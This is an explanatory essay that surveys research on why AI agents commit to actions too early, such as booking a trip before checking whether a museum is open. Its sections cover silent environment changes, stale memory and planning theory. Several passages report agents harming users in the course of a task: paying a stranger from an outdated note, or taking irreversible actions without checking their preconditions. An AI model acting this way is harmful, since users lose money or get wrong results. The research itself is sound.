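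For accidental changes, that depends mainly on how long the interval is. If a fare changes at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour, the probability of at least one change in an interval of $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If the fare changed once an hour on average, an invented rate, the probability of a change would be about 0.05% over 1.77 seconds, 15% over ten minutes and 95% over three hours. Cutting a second or two from the gap between checking the fare and booking would barely help a user who takes three hours to approve the trip. Checking the fare again after approval would help much more.

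### Nothing announces the change

An agent may still run into traces of a silent change. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* with terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They collected successful runs and identified assumptions that the runs depended on but the instructions never mentioned. Then they changed the computer so that one assumption no longer held, while keeping the task solvable. In one example, a successful run depends on being able to save its output in a particular folder. In the changed version, the folder is read-only, but the agent can still finish if it first restores write access.

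On the main set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when conditions changed after the check. GPT-5.5 dropped from 97.0% to 74.5%. On two further sets, the average losses were 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always cope better with the changes. On the main set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes (94.5% against 92.7%) but well below it afterward (61.9% against 74.7%).

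The agents encountered the changes, using the altered part of the computer in more than 90% of runs. The researchers had a language model label how far each agent got from there. According to these labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something had changed in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated the command that had just failed.

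This comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because the model helped build the tasks and served as the basis for the labelling. The researchers also kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once. Even so, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found something similar in a different setting. They placed solutions in the agents' environments, such as documentation saying that a particular command would return the complete answer. In most cases the agents discovered the solution and didn't use it.

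Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions stated what had changed but not what to do about it. They measured how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here each $P$ is a success rate. Recovery averaged 71.7% on the main set, so knowing about the change in advance removed most of the loss, probably because the agent could plan around the change from the start instead of abandoning a plan halfway. The remaining loss, more than a quarter, came from difficulty acting under the new conditions.

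Training on changed tasks can also help. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks and another on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks. The second copy solved 29.5% of the changed test tasks, compared with 11.1% for the first, and also did slightly better on the unchanged tasks.

#### When only the results get worse

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had agents make repeated decisions under a hidden rule. The agents never got an error, whereas a read-only folder eventually produces one. In a factory scenario, for example, the agent might see several readings from a machine and choose among four responses, from mild to drastic. The rule determines which readings matter and whether a high value calls for a stronger or weaker response. The agent can invent test cases to see how each response would score, or move on to the real decisions.

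Partway through, the researchers change the rule without telling the agent. One reading stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. The agent can notice the change if its scores fall or if it repeats an earlier test case and gets a different result.

The best of the eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3% on a scale where random choices score zero and perfect choices score 100%. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9%. Six models had learned to score clearly above chance before conditions changed. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of decisions after the change, and at the end were still 6.9 to 19.2 points lower than before it.

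The researchers also asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. An agent that gave the same description twice may have noticed its scores fall and failed to work out why, but either way it finished the episode with an out-of-date account of the rule.

Repeating an old test case is the most direct way to find out whether a rule still holds. GPT-6 Luna did this less than once per episode on average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about ten times. Most of the stronger models tended to recognise the change better in episodes where they repeated more cases. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most cases, about 16 per episode, and recognised fewer changes than Gemini. When the researchers forced agents to run more tests, average scores fell slightly, by 2.0 points.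 Running more checks is not enough, because an agent also has to choose a useful check and draw the right conclusion from it.

The test is artificial, and in one respect it is easier than real booking. An agent in the test makes many small decisions and sees a score after each batch, so it can lose a few points and adjust. The agent booking a weekend in Berlin books only once, so if the first sign of trouble is a bad outcome, it is too late to adjust.

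### Old notes replace a new lookup

Stored memory makes a silent change harder to notice, because the agent may never look at the thing that changed. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe an assistant that has to repay a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account in its notes. Later the number passes to someone else. The next time the user asks, the assistant retrieves the note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

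To measure this, Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as payments, email, music and messaging. Each agent attempted the same task six times. In one version, nothing relevant changed. In the other, the researchers altered the underlying database after the third attempt, which changed the correct answer or the correct target of an action. Each time, the agent received only the request and the documentation for its tools.

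The table shows the success rates on the 700 main tasks for an agent that started fresh each time and for one that could retrieve its earlier notes.

| Version and attempts | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes, attempts 1–3 | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| Nothing changes, attempts 4–6 | 72.4% | 83.4% |
| Database changes, attempts 1–3 | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Database changes, attempts 4–6 | 68.9% | 18.4% |

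The first two rows matter because agents with memory improve with practice, which would hide some of the damage. The researchers therefore subtracted the ordinary improvement from the effect of the change, a method called difference-in-differences. For the agent with memory this gives

$$(18.4 - 78.4) - (83.4 - 78.6) = -64.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The agent without memory lost only about 3 points, so the same model could find the new facts in most cases when it had no note to rely on.

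When the agent with memory was asked a question again after the change, it gave its old answer in all 1,260 episodes. Its mistakes on action tasks were less consistent but more serious. In 143 of 849 episodes after the change, it acted on the wrong target, for example by paying the wrong person, while the agent without memory did so once. The agent with memory also completed more of these tasks after the change (43.3% compared with 37.1%) because its notes helped it finish the ones that the change hadn't spoiled, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have favoured it.

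Better retrieval doesn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers reworded each request and mixed the notes from 56 tasks together. The memory system still found the right note more than 95% of the time when one was available, but the success rate after the change was only 25.6%.

In a test with changes at irregular times, an agent that discarded notes after two episodes succeeded 69.6% of the time after a change, compared with 12.0% for one that kept them. But discarding notes also made the agent repeat a lot of work when nothing relevant had changed. In the main test, a memory system that reread the facts behind each note before using it succeeded 70.6% of the time after the change and acted on a wrong target once.

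These results come mainly from one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which may be unusually prone to this mistake. In *AdaExploreBench*, it was the only model that did worse when the researchers left past decisions and their results visible, apparently because it relied on results from before the change. The rate of 1,260 out of 1,260 also suggests that the way the memory system presented its notes encouraged the agent to reuse them. Every change in the main test affected the fact that mattered, which would be rare in daily use.

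Thinking harder about the note may not help either. Yin and Du (2026) point out in *GLOVE* that an outdated memory can be consistent with everything else the agent remembers. Their system instead compares the result of each action with the results stored for the same situation. When an unexpected result keeps recurring, the system tests the action again and replaces the old memories. This suits a robot that finds its usual route blocked, but it works less well for payments, because the agent has to send the money before it can detect a change, and a transfer to a stranger produces the same confirmation as a transfer to a friend.

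Agents can also trust an outdated record they have just read, such as a log file that nobody has updated. EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* describes tests in which files, web pages, command outputs and memory-like notes are stale, wrong or deliberately misleading, and the agent should still act on the true state of its surroundings. On the May 2026 leaderboard, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, 55.3% over 275 trials. The next three agents had rates between 68.7% and 76.4%. These figures combine stale information with other kinds of bad evidence, so they don't show how often staleness alone misled the agents. They do show that reading a source just before acting doesn't protect an agent if the source is out of date.

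### How much an error message explains

Agents in these studies do best when they are told about the change, and worst when an old note leads them to skip checking. But the studies use different tasks and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested that effect more directly by introducing different faults into the same 24 tasks, in areas such as travel booking, trading and file management. The six models tested were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning.

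Each faulty run contained one fault, which was one of four kinds. Three kinds produced an explicit error, while the fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Reached the expected end state |
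|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Tool timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Name of an input changed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The first row gives the baselines. Agents sometimes reported a problem when the call had worked, and when the same model ran the same task twice without faults, both runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

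Agents are clearly more likely to notice a fault when it produces an explicit error. They noticed all three kinds of error at almost the same rate, about 32 points above the rate for wrong values, even though the three call for quite different responses. But noticing a fault wasn't enough to recover from it. Agents recognised a missing tool as readily as a timeout, yet a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced their chances of finishing properly. Wang, Hager and colleagues similarly found that agents often failed to find a substitute even after receiving a plain error message.

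Error messages do much to help agents notice a change, but much less to help them respond to it. Agents deal fairly well with temporary faults that a retry will fix. When a fault lasts, they usually notice it, but many don't find another way to complete the task. They are most likely to miss a change when every call succeeds and every reply looks normal.

The good recovery rate for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent could give the user a wrong balance and still count as having recovered. Kraishan altered only what the agent read, left the underlying system correct, and measured recovery by the state of that system.

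Stale information is probably harder to notice than these wrong values. Some of the altered results contradicted something the agent could see, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, whereas yesterday's fare or last year's opening hours wouldn't contradict anything it could see.

Models with extended reasoning treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without it, although they changed their next step more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. Kraishan also told the two Claude versions to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. SafeActBench's general warning about missing evidence had no clear effect either.

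## First explanation: agents lack a working model of the world

According to this explanation, the Berlin agent pays for the hotel because it keeps no model of the trip that allows for the museum being closed. It may have learned a lot about museums from text, but it doesn't maintain an up-to-date description of its situation. Many researchers who argue this way come from automated planning, whose programs do maintain such a description. Their field ran into the problem of unstated preconditions decades before language models existed.

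### No list of preconditions is complete

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of crossing a river by rowboat to explain what he called the qualification problem. A rule for the crossing has to require that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and that they fit each other. Anyone who reads the rule can think of another requirement, such as a hull without leaks, and the rule becomes almost impossible to apply long before it is complete.

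McCarthy's solution was to replace the list with a single condition, that nothing prevents the action. For the Berlin trip, this gives

$$\forall z\,\neg\text{prevents}(z, \text{visit}, s) \;\rightarrow\; \text{seen}(\text{museum}, \text{result}(\text{visit}, s)).$$

In words, if there is no obstacle $z$ to the visit in situation $s$, the user will have seen the museum afterward. Circumscription is a rule that lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. A program with no facts about a closure concludes that the visit will work, and it withdraws that conclusion if it is later given a fact about a closure. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones.

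A program that used only this rule would book the Berlin hotel without checking. McCarthy thought that people and successful programs have to jump to such conclusions, but should treat them differently in puzzles and in life. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver who proposes walking to a bridge has misunderstood the exercise, because by convention a puzzle contains only what it mentions. Someone who met the same six people at a real river would treat "there is no bridge, and the boat is sound" as a hypothesis. McCarthy noted that a program whose plan relied on such a hypothesis could carry out the plan immediately or first look for facts that might change it.

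### The museum trip as a plan with a branch

Classical planners usually work from a model of the task written in PDDL, a standard notation. A simple model of the Berlin trip needs three consequential actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book the room for a weekend | Room free, €210 available | Room booked, €210 spent |
| Buy the train tickets | Seats free, €78 available | Tickets bought, €78 spent |
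| Visit the museum that weekend | Room booked, tickets bought, museum open | Museum seen |

The planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends with "museum seen". None of its actions can open the museum, so the plan works only if the museum is already open that weekend. A basic planner of this kind treats any fact missing from its description as false. If the description doesn't include the fact that the museum is open, the planner will find no plan even when it is open, which is the opposite of the agent's mistake.

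Contingent planning handles facts that the planner doesn't know. The planner keeps a belief state $B$, the set of all situations that are consistent with its information. Before the agent looks anything up, $B$ includes situations in which the museum is open on March 13 and situations in which it is closed. An action $a$ is allowed only if its preconditions hold in all of them:

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s \quad \text{for every } s \in B.$$

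The planner can also use sensing actions, which correspond to an agent's information-gathering calls. A sensing action divides $B$ according to what the agent might find, and the plan continues separately for each result:

```
Look up the museum's opening dates
If it is open on March 13:
    Search for trains and hotels for March 12–14
    Book the room and buy the tickets
    Visit the museum
If it is closed on March 13:
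    Read the reopening date
    Offer the user June 11–13, another museum or no trip
```

These rules alone don't make the planner do the lookup first. It could book the March weekend, discover the closure, and pay for a second weekend in June, and the user would still see the museum. But if the user has only €300 and the March bookings leave €12, the user can't afford a second weekend, so the planner has to do the lookup before paying. It can work this out only if its model includes the budget as well as the opening dates.

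Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that contingent planners and related planners need complete models specified by hand. The planner above checks the museum's dates because the model's author thought to include them, but it would not check for a rail strike that the author had not thought of. The qualification problem remains, and the model's author now has to deal with it. Language models seemed to offer a way around this, since they learn a vast number of preconditions from text without anyone listing them.

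### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, agrees that language models have this kind of knowledge but denies that they plan with it. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he distinguished knowing which actions exist, what they require and what they do from assembling them into a plan that will run, in which no step undoes the conditions another needs. He argued that language models are good at supplying the knowledge, and that people mistake this for the ability to assemble a plan.

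On this account, a model writes a plan by "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that it produces text resembling the plans in its training text without searching through alternatives or checking that each step's preconditions hold. The plan can look fine to a reader who doesn't have to carry it out. Kambhampati's examples were wedding plans and the travel guides that people were then generating with language models and selling to tourists, who were disappointed with them.

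The Berlin run fits this description well. Most accounts of a weekend trip probably go from the train to the hotel to the museum, and most of their writers found the museum open. A plan modeled on those accounts would have no step for checking whether the museum is open.

Kambhampati also doubted that models could fix their plans by criticizing them. That would require a model to be better at verifying plans than at writing them, and Kambhampati saw no reason to expect this. Improvement under human guidance is weak evidence that a model can fix its own plans, because a person who knows the answer can unintentionally steer the model toward it. Kambhampati therefore wanted a separate program to verify the model's suggestions.

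The main evidence came from renaming the actions and objects in planning problems. Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocksworld problems that Kambhampati's group gave it, but its performance collapsed when the researchers disguised the names. Conventional planners still solved the problems, since renaming doesn't affect their structure. Kambhampati took this as a sign that GPT-4 had relied on familiar words.

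### Renamed problems, then and now

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned the group's experiments into a public test with about 26,250 prompts, based on Blocksworld and a package-delivery exercise called Logistics. The disguised versions used either misleading words or random strings. The test had eight kinds of task, including writing a plan, judging whether a given plan would work, and replanning after an unexpected change. The early models, including GPT-4, did poorly on many of them. Even the replanning task didn't cover unannounced changes, because the prompt included a description of what had changed.

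Current models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new problems in each of eight areas. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new Blocksworld problems have hundreds. The models had no tools, and a separate program verified every plan. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

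| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's result is hard to explain as retrieval. Its written reasoning sometimes identified a familiar exercise behind the random names, which may have helped it in four of the eight areas. In the other four, its reasoning never did so, yet it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names.

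Some models now come close to solving PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of its problem sets without help from a conventional planner. Two of those sets use disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse without that help.

Renaming still makes planning harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed many more reasoning tokens for the renamed problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer at any level of renaming.

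Part of Kambhampati's criticism still holds after these results. A conventional planner can guarantee that its plans are valid, and many are guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. A language model offers neither guarantee, as Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge. But the claim that models only retrieve plans no longer describes the best of them. Kambhampati has since turned to newer training methods. The topics listed for a podcast episode, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, include whether reinforcement learning produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval".

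The more important limitation for premature commitment is that all these problems are puzzles in McCarthy's sense, meaning that the prompt contains every relevant fact and the model never has to find anything out. An agent could solve all 360 and still book the Berlin hotel without first opening the museum's page.

### Agents that act without looking

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents 50 tasks in plain English and let them check the current state. It judged every action against a formal model that the agents couldn't see. In one of the five settings, a hospital, the agent assigns patients to beds, and each transfer or discharge leaves a dirty bed behind. An agent that loses track of this may try to put the next patient in a dirty bed.

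In the offline version, the model read a full description and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, the agent used tools. Some tools only returned information, such as the current state or each action's requirements, while others changed the state. A single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

All four models did much worse online than offline, although the online version should have been no harder. An agent could make four information-gathering calls to get the full description, plan as in the offline version, and then carry out the plan. The researchers proved that this strategy does at least as well as offline planning if the agent has enough calls, and every successful offline plan fitted within the call limit. The table shows each model's best result across several prompting methods and agent designs.

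| Model | Solved offline | Solved online |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Agents looked at the current state before 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never looked. Their instructions had warned them that an invalid action would end the attempt and advised them to look when unsure. About two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met.

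The offline models couldn't check the state either, yet they did better, so a failure to check can't explain the whole gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the online agents committed to actions overconfidently. These agents chose one action at a time before they had a complete plan, and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. Adding a second call to the same model to review each proposed action didn't help. The reviewer received the same conversation as the agent and couldn't query the state.

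Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, such as a trip to see the Pergamonmuseum in March. The models recognized this in only 32 of 360 attempts across both versions. They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. Online, an agent that didn't recognize that a task was impossible usually continued until it tried something invalid.

These are old models, and the researchers deliberately chose ones without extended reasoning. The 7.3% figure probably doesn't hold for current agents, given how many lookups Claude Opus 5 made in SafeActBench's filing task. In these tasks, unlike the Berlin trip, a careful agent could also work out the current state from the initial description and its own actions. The tasks therefore show agents losing track of the state, whereas the Berlin agent never had the fact it needed.

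### Acting on what is probably true

Huang and colleagues studied agents that start with incomplete information. In their main test, an agent has to reach a coin in one of nine rooms. It starts with the coin's location but no map of how the rooms connect. The researchers compared two strategies. They told conservative agents to rely only on their observations, so these agents explored in short stages. They told aggressive agents to assume the missing connections and plan all the way to the coin.

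The two strategies usually found the coin about equally often. Aggressive agents ran into far more blocked moves, and without hints about the layout they made only slightly fewer calls to the model than conservative agents. With accurate hints, such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8", they needed about 40% fewer calls. Their mistakes did little harm because a blocked move only produced an error message and left the agent where it was. A mistaken non-refundable booking is harder to reverse, and the researchers recommend the conservative strategy where failures have serious consequences.

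A plan that relies on several likely facts can easily be wrong. If a route depends on five independent connections, each with a probability of 83%, the chance that all five exist is

$$0.83^5 \approx 0.39.$$

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat such hints nearly as facts, but the evidence is mixed. It comes from agents that described the rooms in PDDL for a conventional planner to solve. The agents had instructions to fill in what they didn't know, and the PDDL files they wrote could state that a connection existed but not that it was 83% likely. The agents also used the more probable hints more often, so they didn't ignore the probabilities.

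The conservative agents are harder to reconcile with the idea that models can't tell known facts from assumed ones. Their instructions told them to make this distinction, and almost none of their plans used a connection they had not observed. The study shows that these models can keep to what they have observed when told to, but not which strategy they would choose without instructions.

### Mistakes that produce no error

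In a kitchen, an agent can make a serious mistake without any step failing. It might slice raw chicken on a board and then use the same board for salad. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a latent failure, as opposed to an immediate failure such as trying to chop with a knife the agent isn't holding. The Berlin booking is also a latent failure, since both reservations go through.

Lu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects and asked six models to write plans for 100 recipes. A program carried out each plan and tracked details such as which surfaces had touched raw meat. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17% of its plans free of errors. Latent failures appeared in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's, with the other models in between. Many of these failures were irreversible.

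The 17% understates how well the models handle individual steps. A recipe took about 27 actions on average, and GPT-5.4 made 2.86 errors per plan, or roughly one for every nine actions. Many of the immediate failures came from plans that required the simulated cook to hold more than one thing at a time. The latent failures are more relevant here. Most often, the model failed to track contamination spreading from one object to another. Sometimes it left out an unstated step, such as washing a dirty eggshell, or left the stove on once the food was ready.

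The researchers then told the models to predict how each action would change the kitchen, look for problems, and revise the action if they found any. This simulated foresight cut latent failures per plan by 72% for Claude and 69% for GPT-5.4, but by only 26% for Gemini. They tested the parts of the instruction separately on GPT-5.4 to see which part mattered. They also tried ReAct, a common agent design in which the model sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

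| GPT-5.4's method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Keep track of the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 |

Feedback almost eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones, because a contaminated board produces no error message and the extra actions created more chances for contamination. Keeping track of the state reduced latent failures only when the model also had to identify what could go wrong. If the same is true of travel, an agent could keep a perfect record of fares and bookings and still overlook the museum's opening dates.

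### Stating a fact and keeping track of it

The explanation is most convincing for facts that an agent has not observed. A contingent planner keeps the possibility that a museum is closed in its belief state until a sensing action rules it out. A language-model agent instead has a growing transcript, which includes that possibility only if someone writes it down.

*Belief-State Engine* argues that agents lack a reliable summary of what their history implies about the present, which is a narrower claim than that they lack a world model. If two transcripts contain the same evidence in a different order or wording, an ideal planner would hold the same beliefs after reading either one and could make the same decision. A language model may decide differently because it responds to the text itself.

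The main objection is that the same models often name the missing precondition when asked. In SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 was far better at judging proposed actions than at carrying out the same tasks. Current models also solve hard problems in mathematics and software, and the best of them now rival conventional planners. They probably could not do this without being able to represent a situation and reason about it.

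A defender of the explanation can reply that stating a fact when asked is different from keeping track of the state of the world during a task. A question such as "Could anything spoil this trip?" prompts the model to consider a closure, but nobody asks it during the booking. An agent that kept track of the world's state would keep considering that question from the first train search until it paid.

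Success in mathematics doesn't refute this, because a mathematical problem is also a puzzle in McCarthy's sense. It states its assumptions, so an unmentioned fact can't make a correct proof wrong. Software tasks are less completely specified, but an agent can run its code and see many of its mistakes immediately.

The reply works only for a weaker version of the explanation. The claim that models can't represent that a museum can close doesn't fit their verdicts in SafeActBench or the results in *SIMMER*, where GPT-5.4 avoided most of its latent failures once it had to think about the effects of each action. It remains plausible that models can work out the state of the world but often don't, or don't keep it up to date, unless something prompts them.

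Even the weaker version doesn't easily explain the SafeActBench agents that acted without a decisive record, since nearly all of them had called the tool that should have supplied it. Some may have called it out of routine, but others probably considered the record relevant and acted without it anyway, which a failure to think of the record can't explain.

An agent with a better model of the world would still have to choose what to check, because a trip can fail for more reasons than any agent could look into. McCarthy's program could represent every obstacle it knew of and still carry out its plan without looking for more. Whoever writes a contingent plan decides in advance which uncertainties to check, but a language-model agent has to decide for itself while it works.

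Researchers would have to probe the model's internal activations to find out whether the Berlin agent represented the possibility of a closure at all when it paid for the room.

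## Second explanation: the knowledge is there but does not reach the action

According to the second explanation, known as the knowing-doing gap, the Berlin agent has the knowledge it needs but pays without checking first. The agent can say that museums close for renovation and that a traveler should check before paying, and its internal activations may carry that information even as it requests the payment.

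The first two explanations differ on whether the model represents a possible closure when it pays. The trajectory can't show whether it does, so most of the evidence comes from tasks much simpler than booking a trip, in which researchers know exactly which fact matters.

### Walk or drive?

One such task is a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and has to choose between walking and driving. Driving is right because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and 42 chose "walk" (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five chose "drive" every time and 33 never did.

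The wrong answers mostly cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to a pure knowing-doing gap when it mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose "walk". Perplexity's Sonar, by contrast, first chose the right answer, "drive", without using the constraint. Its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but chose "walk" every time.

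A single question can't show how common the problem is, Opper has a commercial interest in showing that models need help, and a sizeable minority of people also choose "walk". Newer models have replaced those tested, but their answers would be hard to interpret because their training text probably includes the question and its solution.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions in 20 groups of five. One group varies the car wash question, for example by asking whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Eight models averaged 40% on this group. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got every answer wrong. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to activate that knowledge, because walking is usually the sensible way to reach somewhere nearby. This is plausible, but Tang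 didn't separately ask the models whether the car must be present, so the scores alone can't confirm it.

Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the group by 13 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 7. Neither change means much, because they amount to two answers and one answer out of 15. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals cover only 300 answers per model, 15 of them in this group.

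### Taking the constraint away

A model that answers "drive" may have noticed that the car has to be there, or it may tend to choose the more cautious option. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) separates these possibilities with four versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios. The examples below are invented to show the pattern.

| Version | What the prompt contains | Right answer |
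|---|---|---|
| Original | The user wants to wash the car | Drive |
| Removed | The user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk |
| Stated | The original, plus "The car has to be at the car wash" | Drive |
| Neutral | The original, plus "The car wash opened a few years ago" | Drive |

The neutral sentence shows whether any extra sentence would help, whatever it says. The researchers tested 14 models, including these five:

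| Model | Original | Removed | Stated | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 76.5% | 94.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 86.8% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

Seven of the 14 models did more than 10 points better on the original version than on the version with the constraint removed, so they tend to apply a constraint even when it doesn't hold. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of them, and its perfect record on the car wash question may partly reflect this tendency. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and its larger version, had the opposite bias. The other five were fairly balanced.

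Stating the constraint brought 13 of the 14 models to at least 91%, while the neutral sentence lowered every model's score. Models can use the constraint once it is in the text, but this doesn't show that they represented it beforehand, because the added sentence supplies it.

### Looking for the constraint inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to test whether they carry a given piece of information. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell the original prompts from the removed ones, using activations at the end of the prompt in two open models, whose internals anyone can examine. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested each probe on scenarios it hadn't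 seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by memorization.

The researchers conclude that both models represent whether the constraint applies. But the two sets of prompts also differ in wording, so the probes may be detecting patterns in how the researchers rewrote the scenarios. GPT-OSS-20B's results give some reason to suspect this. Its probe already reached 87.5% accuracy at layer 4 of about 24, when the model had done little processing, and later layers added almost nothing. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy kept rising until layer 27, so the later layers probably compute something relevant.

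If a model used what the probe detects, a stronger probe signal should go with a stronger preference for the right answer. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 is a perfect match. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge doesn't reach the decision. However, the correlation would also be low if the probe had only learned to recognize wording.

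### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly. The researchers ran a model on the version with the constraint stated and saved its activations at one layer, at the last position in the prompt. They then ran it on the original version, replaced the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and measured how much the model's preference changed. Their measure was

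$$g = \ln \frac{p(\text{right answer})}{p(\text{tempting answer})}.$$

The unit of $g$ is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. Each additional nat multiplies the odds in favor of the right answer by about 2.7. The odds in this table come from the average values of $g$.

| Model and prompt | Odds before | Odds after | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 4 to 1 | 2,400 to 1 | +6.38 nats |
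| Qwen3-14B, removed | 5.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | −0.84 nats |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 1.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | −0.07 nats |
| GPT-OSS-20B, removed | 1.05 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | +0.03 nats |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch had a very large effect where the constraint applied and a modest one where it didn't. This suggests that the saved activations carried something more specific than a general push toward "drive". But they came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the patch shows that Qwen3-14B acts on the constraint when given it, as the added sentence had already shown. It doesn't show that the model had the constraint available but unused when it read the original prompt.

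Li and colleagues call GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of knowledge that fails to reach the decision, because its probe succeeded and its patch did nothing. A simpler explanation is that the patch, applied at the end of the prompt, may have come too early. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers measured its preference before it had written any. On the removed prompts, that preference was almost evenly split, yet the model answered 87% of them correctly in the main test, so it probably makes most of its decision while reasoning. The researchers also note that patching more than one layer might succeed.

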